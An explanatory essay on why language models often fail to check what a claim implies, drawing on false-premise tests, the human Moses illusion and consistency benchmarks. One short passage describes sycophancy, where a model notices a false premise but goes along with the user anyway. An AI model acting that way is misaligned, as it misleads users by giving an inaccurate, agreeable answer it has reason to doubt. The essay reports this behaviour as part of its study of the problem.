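# Language models that know the facts but do not check what a claim implies

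## Knowing a fact and failing to use it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The facts it picks up during training, many of which it can later produce without documents or a search engine, are its stored knowledge. A model can have the right stored knowledge and fail to use it. For example, it can answer several factual questions correctly and still accept a claim that those answers together rule out.

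Suppose that in 2026 a user tells a chatbot that their grandmother has just turned 80 and remembers dancing in the street when the Second World War ended. They want questions to ask her about that day for a family history. Someone who turns 80 in 2026 was born in 1946, but the war ended in 1945, so the claim is false. The grandmother may be retelling her own mother's story, or the user may have her age wrong. A model that just supplies the questions has accepted the claim, even though it would probably give the right year for the end of the war and do the subtraction if asked.

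The claim about the dancing is a premise, because the request takes it for granted and asks about something else. A false-premise question takes something false for granted, and the right response includes saying so. To recognize a false premise, a model needs an implication check, in which it works out what else would have to be true if the claim were true and compares that with what it knows.

### The five steps of an implication check

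1. Start. Something has to set the check going. The writer wanted interview questions, not a verdict on dates, and nothing in the message looks odd. When this step fails, the model just does what the request asks.
2. Derive a consequence. If she remembers dancing, she was alive in 1945 and old enough to dance and to remember it, which puts her birth around 1941 at the latest and her age now at about 85. A model can derive the wrong thing here, or something true and useless, such as that she must be quite old.
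3. Retrieve the facts. The check needs the year the war ended and also the current year, which is easy to overlook. A model that takes the present to be 2024 will put the birth in 1944, and the impossibility shrinks to an implausibly gifted one-year-old.
4. Compare. The numbers 1946 and 1945 have to meet. They differ by one, and a model may have both in front of it and treat them as close enough.
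5. Respond. The contradiction has to reach the reply. A model can fail even here, by mentioning the problem and then carrying on as if it did not exist.

*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) rates replies to false claims on a five-point scale that gives this last failure its own score. A reply scores 1 if it reinforces the error, 2 if it ignores the error and answers directly, and 3 if it points the error out but still answers on the false premise. It scores 4 if it only corrects the error, and 5 if it also answers the question properly (for the grandmother, perhaps by suggesting questions about what her parents told her). The scale is much less informative about the earlier steps, because a model that never started the check and one that started it but got the comparison wrong can produce the same list of questions and both score 2.

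The five steps describe what the task requires, but a network need not carry them out in this order or as separate operations. A hop is one step of fact retrieval or inference. Answering "When did the war end?" takes one hop, while checking the grandmother claim takes several. A model can write out the intermediate steps before it answers, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. It can also do the inference inside the network without writing the steps out, which is called latent reasoning. Latent reasoning has often failed on questions that require combining just two facts.

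### Diagnosing the failure

A failure counts as a failure to check only if the model has each of the facts, can draw the inference when asked, and does not draw it unprompted.

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) offers a workable test for the first condition. It samples ten answers to a direct question, groups those that match the correct answer in meaning, and counts the fact as known if that group is at least as large as any group of identical wrong answers.

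A model that passes such a test may still fail to recall the fact when the question is asked from a different direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes having a fact from being able to recall it, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model encodes a fact if it can usually supply it in at least one of two prompts that recreate the original passage. It knows the fact only if it usually answers all four of the plain questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction (from the venue to the band that first played there, say, when the text went from the band to the venue). GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning or its built-in equivalent. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded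 but could not recall directly. This matters little in the grandmother example, because the end of the Second World War is such a well-rehearsed fact. It matters a lot for claims that depend on obscure facts, where a model can answer the direct question and then fail to retrieve the fact for reasons unrelated to checking.

The second condition depends on how much information the test question includes. "Could someone born in 1946 remember the end of the war?" states the birth year, so the model only has to recall when the war ended and compare the dates. If the question is "Is anything in this message impossible?", the model has only the starting information and must work out the birth year itself. A model that answers only the first question correctly has trouble deriving the consequence, and telling it to be more careful may not help much.

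Ignorance is the easiest thing to distinguish from this failure, because a model that does not know when the war ended fails the first condition. Invented facts are harder to distinguish, since a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have produced the right one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) proposed a test for this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They asked each model the questions it had got wrong again, using up to 30 paraphrases per question and varying the instructions and sampling settings, without adding information. They called an error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if every version produced a confident wrong one.

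In two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations; in the other 2% the model expressed uncertainty. With an added instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, but semantic illusions stayed at 64%. The instruction mostly helped when the model didn't know the answer, and did almost nothing for errors where the model had the answer but failed to use it.

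I would not use the 62% to estimate how often models skip a check, because it comes from ordinary trivia questions without false premises. One right answer to any version of a question was also enough to label it a semantic illusion. The typical semantic illusion was answered correctly in only 13–17% of the paraphrases, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

A model may also detect the problem and go along with the user anyway, which researchers call sycophancy. In this case, the first four steps succeed and the last one fails. We can't tell from the reply alone whether this happened, so we have to look at the model's written reasoning, if there is any, or inside the network.

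### How a model stores and produces facts

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which makes an addition:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. The running list of numbers at each position is called the hidden state. The model produces its next word from the last position's hidden state after the final layer.

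The facts are spread through the network's weights, the numbers learned in training. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) showed that feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights, work like key-value memories. Each key responds to a pattern in the text, and its value makes the model more likely to output words that tend to follow that pattern.

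In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how a stored fact reaches the output. They gave two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked attention at chosen layers to see how the predictions changed. They found that early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at the subject (Beats Music). Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last position, which uses it to extract the one attribute needed, Apple. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The study covered only sentences that the models completed correctly, and the extraction pattern held for about 70% of those.

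If larger models work in a similar way, the grandmother example is less surprising. The words "Second World War" may well bring 1945 into the hidden state, along with much other information. But nothing in the message requires an end date, so nothing prompts the model to extract that date and compare it with a birth year, which the message doesn't give either. This is an inference from a simple case to a complicated one, and no experiment described here tests it.

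Researchers study what a hidden state contains by training a probe, a small classifier, to detect some property in it, such as whether a question is unsound. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) shows how far a probe's results and a model's own answers can diverge. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, clinical cases written by physicians, some of them hazardous. A probe on one layer separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random benign one. The model's written output flagged only 45.1% of the hazards.

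The study reports this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but that figure subtracts a share of cases from an AUROC, which is a ranking score in different units. The gap is still real, because a probe with that AUROC must catch at least 82% of the hazards if false alarms are allowed on 10% of the benign cases.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) therefore applies two tests to questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where the car has to be there. The first test is whether a probe can read from the hidden state that the requirement applies. The second is whether the strength of that signal predicts which answer the model leans towards. Models that pass only the first test have the information but do not use it to decide. In the grandmother example, this would mean that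 a probe could read "impossible" from the hidden state while the model still replied with interview questions.

### The same lapse in people

Psychologists have studied a similar failure since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people say two, even though most of them know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions would contain errors, and checked afterwards that they knew the relevant facts. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) reports that people still missed the error 52.3% of the time across four such questions. For the Moses question alone, the figure was 80%, according to an article in The Conversation by a psychologist who studies the effect.

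The rate varies a lot with the wording. Büttner's table of studies up to 2001 lists rates from about 9% to the original 52%. The 9% comes from a French experiment that put the wrong name where readers would look for it, in a sentence of the form "It was Moses who...". When a different word was in that position, people missed the error 34% of the time. The choice of wrong name matters too. Hardly anyone accepts Nixon in place of Noah on the Ark, but *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* found that people do accept Louis Armstrong in place of Neil Armstrong on the Moon.

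Having relevant knowledge but failing to apply it is called knowledge neglect (Marsh and Umanath, *Knowledge Neglect*, 2014). It is common even among people who ought to do better. *Fact or Fake?* (Fazio, 2020) describes a study in which Duke undergraduates who could later give the correct fact had missed the error in 41% of questions that contained one.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions with errors from both fields, such as one about the US state where the forty-niners went looking for oil (they were looking for gold). The students caught more errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the errors were bold and underlined, so careless reading does not explain these misses well.

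Politeness is not the explanation either. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, included "This question can't be answered in this form" as an option under every question, so participants could reject the distorted ones. They still fell for 54% of the distorted questions, and for 52% when facts they did not know were excluded. In another experiment, offering up to 12 euros for correct answers reduced errors by 16%. Whether people are just being polite is the human version of the question about sycophancy in models, and people mostly seem not to notice the distortion.

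Psychologists disagree about why people fail to use facts they know. One view is that people do not search their memory for contradictions unless something prompts them. *Validation of illustrated texts* sets out the other view, that readers check everything they read, but only by crudely matching features. Moses, like Noah, is a male leader in the Bible, so readers accept him in Noah's place. The first view puts the failure at the start of the five steps, and the second puts it at the comparison. The two views suggest different remedies, and the same ambiguity arises with language models.

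In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found that people caught more errors when errors were more common, and that an error someone has missed tends to turn up in that person's later answers. This makes the usual knowledge check less reliable, because the distorted question can damage the knowledge that the researcher then tests. It probably also makes the illusion look smaller than it is.

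### Where the parallel breaks down

Researchers can reset a model's conversation before checking whether it knows a fact, so the first question doesn't affect the second answer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested models this way with 50 new questions of the Moses type. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid". If a model answered Gaudí, the researchers reset it and asked where the church was, and counted the error as an illusion only if the model then said Barcelona. The version of GPT-3 from late 2022 fell for 72% of the questions, and people fell for 64%. GPT-4, a few months later, gave the correct response to 88%.

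Within about one generation of models, performance went from worse than people's to much better than people's on an illusion that people have kept falling for since 1981. This improvement does not show that models learned to check claims in general. A Moses question has one wrong word, which a single stored fact exposes, whereas the grandmother's message has no wrong word, and its error appears only after a subtraction that nobody asked for. The two errors are also easy to miss for different reasons. Moses resembles Noah, while the message describes something that used to be true. For decades, 80-year-olds did remember the end of the war, and much of the text that models learn from dates from those decades.

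People also seem to have a faint sense that something is off. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had participants answer under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then let them reconsider at leisure. Those who fell for the illusion were less confident than they were on sound questions, even in their hurried first answers. It is unclear whether models have anything similar. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examined cases where a model cannot produce a name that it may still recognize, and found that the model's own reports did not reliably indicate which names it would recognize. How much a model reported depended mostly on its model family. This evidence is indirect because the study tested missing names rather than missed contradictions. However, the clinical study of Qwen found a signal in the hidden state that partly predicted whether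 the model would flag a hazard or miss it (AUROC 0.81). The model still missed more than half of the hazards, even if this signal is the counterpart of a person's unease.

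## Testing whether a model's answers agree with one another

Researchers can look for unused knowledge without access to a model's hidden state by comparing its answers with one another. They take two claims, A and B, where A entails B, meaning that B must be true if A is. They ask the model whether A is true, then ask in a fresh conversation whether B is true. If it answers yes to A and no to B, at least one answer is wrong, and the researchers can tell this without knowing which.

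The grandmother's story gives two claims, the first of which implies the second. Claim A is that a woman who turns 80 in 2026 remembers dancing on the day the Second World War ended. Claim B is that the same woman was alive on that day. A model that accepts A but rejects B has accepted A even though it can produce the fact that rules it out, which is that she was not alive that day.

The violation rate, usually written τ, is the share of applicable pairs in which this happens:

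τ = (pairs where the model affirms A and denies B) / (pairs where the model affirms A)

Suppose a test has 200 pairs of statements in which A implies B, and the model affirms A in 120 of them. If it denies B in 18 of those 120, its contradiction rate τ is 18/120, or 15%, and its consistency (1 − τ) is 85%. The other 80 pairs don't count, because denying A implies nothing about B. This is a weakness in the test, since a model that denies nearly everything has few chances to contradict itself.

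Some tests ask for probabilities instead of a yes or no. If A entails B, then B is true whenever A is, and perhaps at other times too, so

P(B) ≥ P(A)

Suppose A implies B, but a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.2. A bettor could make money from the model without knowing anything about the war. The bettor sells the model a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if A is true, and buys one from it for 0.20 that pays 1 if B is true. If A is true, B is too, and the two payouts cancel. If A is false, the bettor owes nothing and may still collect on B. Either way, the bettor keeps at least 0.50.

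### Correcting the answers from outside

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) put about 12,500 simple statements about 85 animals and plants to Macaw, a question-answering model, and checked its answers against 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The answers broke 27.5% of the rules that applied. Most of the errors were false statements that Macaw accepted, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

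The researchers corrected the model's answers without changing the model itself. They used a constraint solver, a program that searches for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty. Overturning an answer adds a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. For instance, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.9 in the first answer and 0.7 in the second, and the rule that nothing is both has a weight of 1. The penalty is 1 for keeping both answers, 0.9 for overturning "plant", and 0.7 for overturning "vertebrate". Overturning "plant" would also break other rules, because the model answered that a pine is a tree. The solver therefore overturns "vertebrate".

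With the solver, consistency rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. This mostly shows that the solver works, since it enforces the same rules used to measure consistency. Accuracy also rose, from 69.3 to 85.8 on F1, a score that falls both when a model misses true statements and when it accepts false ones. This result is more interesting, but the gain is probably overstated because the researchers labelled only some of the statements by hand and derived the rest from the rules.

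BeliefBank also had a second repair, which is closer to an implication check. With each new question, the system included three of the model's earlier answers, chosen because they might clash with the new one. Macaw answered that a swallow has gills, but answered no when the question came with its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The model could already produce the relevant fact, but used it only when the fact appeared with the question. Including earlier answers raised consistency to 81.0% and F1 to 79.5 without the solver, and to 97.0% and 86.6 with it.

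BeliefBank relies on rules collected by hand, which limits it to topics where someone has collected them. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces the rules with a second model, trained to classify whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Its example is a model that answers that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet. The paper's system, ConCoRD, estimates how each pair of answers is related and then uses a solver to choose the best set of answers. On the BeliefBank questions, it raised Macaw's consistency from 83.5% to 92.0% and its F1 from 0.831 to 0.914. Giving the solver the hand-collected rules instead of the estimated relations made the answers more consistent, at 93.4%, but less accurate, with an F1 of 0.862.

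*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the model supplies the rules itself. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, the model generates statements that would together entail the answer. The system then asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the inference holds, and repeats the process for the new statements. This produces a network of more than 350 statements per question on average, which a solver makes as consistent as it can. On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96%, while accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

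In about 30% of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, the system had not generated a rule that the right answer depended on. One question asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, and the system chose a lung over the liver because it had not generated the rule that a person with two lungs can manage with one. A solver cannot fix this failure, which occurs at the second of the five steps, deriving the consequence that matters. In about another 30%, the model's high confidence in a false belief led the solver to overturn a correct one. For example, the model had high confidence that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver overturned its correct belief that deltas do not always provide fresh water.

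All three systems correct the model's answers after it has given them but leave the model unchanged, so it will contradict itself again without the solver. A later method, Deductive Closure Training, tries to change the model itself.

### Asking a model to judge its own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7+8 is, but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. To test for this kind of mismatch, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) asked a model a question, then asked the same model whether its answer was right. The test, described in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, needs no rules.

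A model could pass the simplest version of the test by calling every answer correct. The researchers therefore asked for a right answer and a deliberately wrong one, or showed two options in random order, so that a model that ignored the content would score about 50%. GPT-4 averaged 76%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, averaged 60%. GPT-4 scored 95% on trivia, but only 52% when it had to write in the voice of a given persona and then identify which persona had probably written the text.

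The researchers reduced this inconsistency by training Alpaca only on cases in which its answer and its verdict agreed, then repeating the process. Consistency rose to 93%. Answer quality also improved by 16% and verdict accuracy by 6.3%, although the researchers never told the model which answers were right. Agreement between an answer and a verdict therefore seems to be a rough but usable sign that both are correct.

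### Contradictory probabilities

Consistency tests are especially useful for forecasts, since nobody can grade a forecast until the event has happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues checked forecasts against ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One was the entailment rule. Another, negation, requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. They scored each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it, and counted the violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election.

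OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, failed the negation check in 58% of cases built from prediction-market questions and 52% of those built from news articles. It failed the entailment check in 27% and 18% of cases, respectively. The entailment rates are lower partly because that check is easier to pass by chance. Two probabilities picked at random are in the right order half the time, but they rarely add up to 1, as the negation check requires.

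Forecasters that broke fewer rules also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between total violations and forecasting error was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions, but for the entailment rule alone it was 0.51 and 0.21. Some of this correlation arises because better models both break fewer rules and forecast more accurately.

Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent by asking it several related questions and adjusting its answers until a bettor could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. The adjusted forecasts broke the targeted rule less often, but they did not reliably follow other rules better or become more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks, including negation, by answering 50% to every question.

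Recent models do much better on the simplest rules. One of these is the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" cannot be more probable than A, because it entails A. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on this rule with 50 items in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, and Mistral Large, the worst of the five, broke it in 10% of cases. The same models did far worse when a larger dose of some factor should have made an outcome more likely. In 28–33% of those cases, they rated the outcome less likely at the larger dose. Breaking the conjunction rule is a textbook example of human irrationality, so models may have learned to recognize questions about it.

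Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models a harder task, in which the probabilities depend on something that the model has to infer. For example, a prompt contains a news source's track record and its report of some event. The model has to say how likely the event is, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the event is if the source is careful or careless. The answers should satisfy the law of total probability:

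P(event) = P(careful) × P(event if careful) + P(careless) × P(event if careless)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that a source is careful, and says an event has a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Those answers imply that the event's overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If the model answers 0.65 when asked directly, that answer is 15 percentage points below the one its other answers imply. Each question went to the model in a separate call, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

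GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 points. On fault-diagnosis logs described in words, two smaller models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, missed by the equivalent of 2 or 3 points for probabilities near 50%. When the event was a claim made up of several linked sub-claims, they missed by the equivalent of about 15 and 19 points. This suggests that the smaller models have trouble combining several facts. The prompts supplied all the evidence, so the experiment did not test how well models recall facts from training.

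Models that reasoned longer did not give more consistent answers. The two most consistent models used 400–500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400–7,200. In every model, the least consistent answers also tended to be furthest from the truth, which makes inconsistency a useful warning sign. This is partly because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the right value.

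### The effect of wording

All these tests assume that a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same thing differently. Li, He and Li (2026) show in *Beyond Calibration* that this can be far from true. In 480 pairs of questions, they asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. They switched off the model's reasoning and first took its answer from the probability that its reply would begin with "yes". By this measure, it answered no to both questions in 196 pairs. When they had the model write out its probabilities instead, both answers fell on the same side of 50% in only 57 pairs. The rate of contradictions therefore depends on how the model is asked as well as on the model itself. It also varies a lot between models. Li and colleagues note that an earlier study found that GPT-5 follows the negation rule almost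 perfectly.

Rewording a question can separate unstable answers from beliefs that really conflict. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency, but GLM's inconsistency mostly changed direction from one wording to the next, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. Gemini's largely persisted across all three wordings, so asking again would not help.

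Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, use this sensitivity as a measure of how far to trust an answer. They put a sentence on the same topic, but with no bearing on the answer, in front of a question. For example, a remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career comes before a question about which EP Rosalía released in 2019. They collect 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and compute

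cross-contextual consistency = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

where the distance runs from 0 to 1. If the answers barely change, the score is close to 1.

The researchers tested 16 models on six benchmarks and ten more models on one of those benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the method scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 79% for repeating the question and measuring how often the answers agreed. The advantage was larger on arithmetic word problems (92% against 86%), but on high-school statistics neither method did much better than chance (60% and 58%). The method compares a question only with itself and doesn't test the consequences of an answer, so it can show that an answer is unreliable but not that it conflicts with something else the model would say.

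### Consistency through silence

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, deal with the loophole that lets a model avoid contradictions by affirming very little. They give a model some premises and ask whether a conclusion follows from them, then ask separately whether its negation follows. Call the probabilities of answering yes p and q. Consistent premises cannot support both the conclusion and its negation, so a model should not be confident in both. The measures are

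commitment = p + q

violation = the amount by which p + q exceeds 1, or 0 if it does not

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, commitment is 1.3 and the violation is 0.3. With p = q = 0.05, commitment is only 0.1 and there is no violation, but the model's answers are uninformative.

On 204 logic problems, Qwen2.5-3B had by far the lowest average violation, 0.025, so it would rank first on consistency alone. But it gave a definite verdict on only 7.4% of the problems, or about 15. TinyLlama-1.1B gave a definite verdict on 79.4% and violated the rule on every problem. Answering no to both questions is sometimes correct, because in 62 of the problems the premises neither prove nor disprove the claim. A perfect model would therefore give a definite verdict on about 70% of the problems.

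The study tested small, already old models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so its figures are weak evidence about current ones. But any model can achieve a low violation rate by affirming very little, so the rate means little unless the researchers also report how often the model affirmed anything.

### Moore's paradox and remembered rules

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Someone who asserts that it is raining implies that they believe it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. Working out why the sentence is odd therefore requires something like checking what the first half implies.

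Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this kind. The models mostly judged them odder than ordinary sentences but less bad than outright contradictions, as people do. The wording alone does not explain this, because the models accepted the sentences more often when the speaker was a pupil reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, which implies no belief. With reasoning switched on, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences.

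The researchers then tested whether the models reach this verdict by reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations and asked each model how likely a speaker in each one would be to say the sentence. Separately, they asked which situations a speaker who said it might be in. A model that derived the second answer from the first would never name a situation in which it had predicted that no speaker would say the sentence.

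Many models gave answers that disagreed with one another. In one situation, the speaker is like a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results but cannot bring herself to believe that the skywalk is safe. Most of the models ruled out a certain sentence for a speaker in this position, but when given that sentence, many of the same models concluded that the speaker was in this position. This kind of mismatch occurred in 2–34% of the situations where it could, depending on the model family, and in 27–58% with reasoning switched on.

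The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts, and models often applied a known rule about such sentences. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this could explain the mismatches. A model can apparently recognize a famous contradiction without deriving it, so a correct verdict on a well-known example is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one.

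### Why consistent answers are not enough

Consistent answers can all be false. A model that answers that the Second World War ended in 1955 can also label the grandmother's story true, along with everything that follows from it, and have a violation rate of zero. Wu and colleagues likewise found benchmark questions on which models kept giving wrong answers whatever sentence came first. Making answers consistent can also make them worse. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and BeliefBank's solver combined these hints and changed the correct answer to say that a rat is a cat.

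The larger problem in measuring whether models check implications is that the researcher does much of the work. In a consistency test, the researcher or another program usually chooses which claim to check, picks a consequence, asks the model about it and compares the two answers. The model often only retrieves facts and makes whatever inference the second question requires. Even in REFLEX, where the model proposes the rules, outside software prompts it to do so.

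When claim A implies claim B, inconsistent answers about them are more informative than consistent ones. If a model affirms A and denies B under several wordings, it had the information it needed to check A but did not use it when it answered the question about A. If it affirms both, the answers alone don't show whether it tested A against B or just answered two familiar questions correctly, one at a time.

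Consistency tests measure whether a model has the knowledge it needs to check a claim. To show whether the model habitually makes that check, a test must put claim A inside a request for something else, as in the grandmother's case, without mentioning B.

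## What makes a model start checking a claim

If the user in the grandmother example had not said which day she remembers, the chatbot would have had a reason to stop and ask, because it cannot write useful questions about an unspecified day. The actual message gives it no such reason, because it contains everything the task needs, even though one part is false.

The model has the same information about the war in both cases. Whether it checks the claim seems to depend largely on how the claim enters the conversation and whether the model can continue the task by accepting it.

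### The same claim in different forms

In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) collected false claims circulating online and tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on them. They worded each claim in five ways. One version asked whether the claim was true. The others stated it as a fact, told a personal story around it, argued for it, or presupposed it.

A presupposition is something that must be true for a sentence to make sense. The question "How far should you live from 5G towers to avoid radiation?" presupposes that the towers give off radiation worth avoiding. The models did worst on presupposed claims, passing on the misinformation in about 60% of their replies.

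Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models reinforce false claims. In a multiple-choice test with equal numbers of true and false claims, Llama 3.1 70B judged 81.8% correctly, so it misjudged at most about 36% of the false ones. Yet when a question took a false claim for granted, it reinforced the claim in 57% of its replies. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, did so in 25.8%. Three smaller models did worse on the claims they were less certain about, so how firmly a model knows the fact still matters.

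Models can also check a claim when the question doesn't call for it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. In one, the user says "I believe" that the % symbol is also called an octothorpe, then asks whether they believe this. The answer is yes, since the user has just said so. GPT-4o answered no, because an octothorpe is the # symbol. On average, 15 models confirmed 92.1% of the true beliefs that users stated in the first person but only 54.4% of the false ones. For false beliefs held by someone else, the figure was 80.7%.

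The published version of the study, from November 2025, covers 24 models. Those released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that...", they were only 1.6% less likely to acknowledge a false one. In an interview with Stanford University (2025), one of the researchers said that reasoning models had similar trouble.

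Some of the KaBLE errors don't involve a check. GPT-4o sometimes replied that it could not determine what the user believed, even though the user had just said. But when a model corrects the user, it has checked the claim without being asked and given the result instead of answering the question. The claim about the octothorpe draws attention because it has its own sentence and "I believe" marks it as something a person could be wrong about, while the claim about 5G has neither feature.

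### Usable and useless premises

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested whether a model is less likely to question a premise it can use. He took maths problems for schoolchildren and added a made-up premise to each question. In one problem, Jones has 14 of some item, with no price given. Asked "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", the model replied that it had no financial information and could not work out the total. When the premise was that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42.

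The problem supports neither premise, but only the price is any use in a calculation. Madiraju crossed this difference with a second one, whether the premise was about a person in the problem or somebody who did not appear in it. That made four conditions, with 150 items in each. He recorded how often four open models flagged that the question had no answer, and how often they gave an answer anyway. These are the results for premises about a person in the problem:

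| Model | Flagged, useless premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Across all conditions, flagging fell by 8 to 30 percentage points when the premise was usable, and answering rose by 9 to 37 points. The drop in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it did not disappear. Some replies flagged the problem and answered anyway, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%. With a usable premise, Qwen2.5-3B must have done both in at least 22% of its replies.

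The useless premise gives no price, so the model can't complete the calculation and reports that it can't. It could do this without checking whether Jones was born in Ohio. With a price, the model can complete the calculation, and nothing else in the problem prompts it to check where the price came from.

Madiraju points out that answering $42 is reasonable. Nobody told the models to reject premises that appeared only in the question, "given that" usually means the reader should assume what follows, and the premises were unsupported rather than false. The experiment therefore shows what models do by default, not that they fail to check premises when asked. But on reading-comprehension passages, models sometimes wrote that the passage itself stated the invented figure, which is harder to excuse than assuming it for the sake of the question.

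A second experiment compared asking about a missing fact with asserting it. When asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model replied that the passage did not give the number. When told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants and asked for the total population, it answered 4,800. On the maths problems, asserting the missing fact lowered the flagging rate by 38 points in Gemma-4-E2B, 28 in Qwen2.5-3B and 11 in Qwen2.5-7B. On the reading passages, it lowered the rate by 42 points in Gemma-4-E2B, while the two Qwen models flagged nearly everything either way.

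In a third experiment, Madiraju gave Gemma-4-E2B partly worked solutions and either deleted an intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one. This is a better test of checking, because the model could have found the mistake by going back to the problem. When the number was missing from an early, middle or late step, the model reached the right answer 41.6%, 77.5% and 97.9% of the time. When the number was wrong instead, those rates fell to 18.6%, 22.5% and 34.5%. The model flagged the wrong number in only 34% of cases.

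The pattern changed when the models had to judge someone else's solution. Gemma-4-26B rejected 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. The low rate for deleted steps is not necessarily a failure, because a judge can reasonably accept a solution if the missing step is easy to fill in. But models evidently do sometimes notice a usable falsehood, at least when their task is to look for faults. All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the size of these effects in leading models is unknown.

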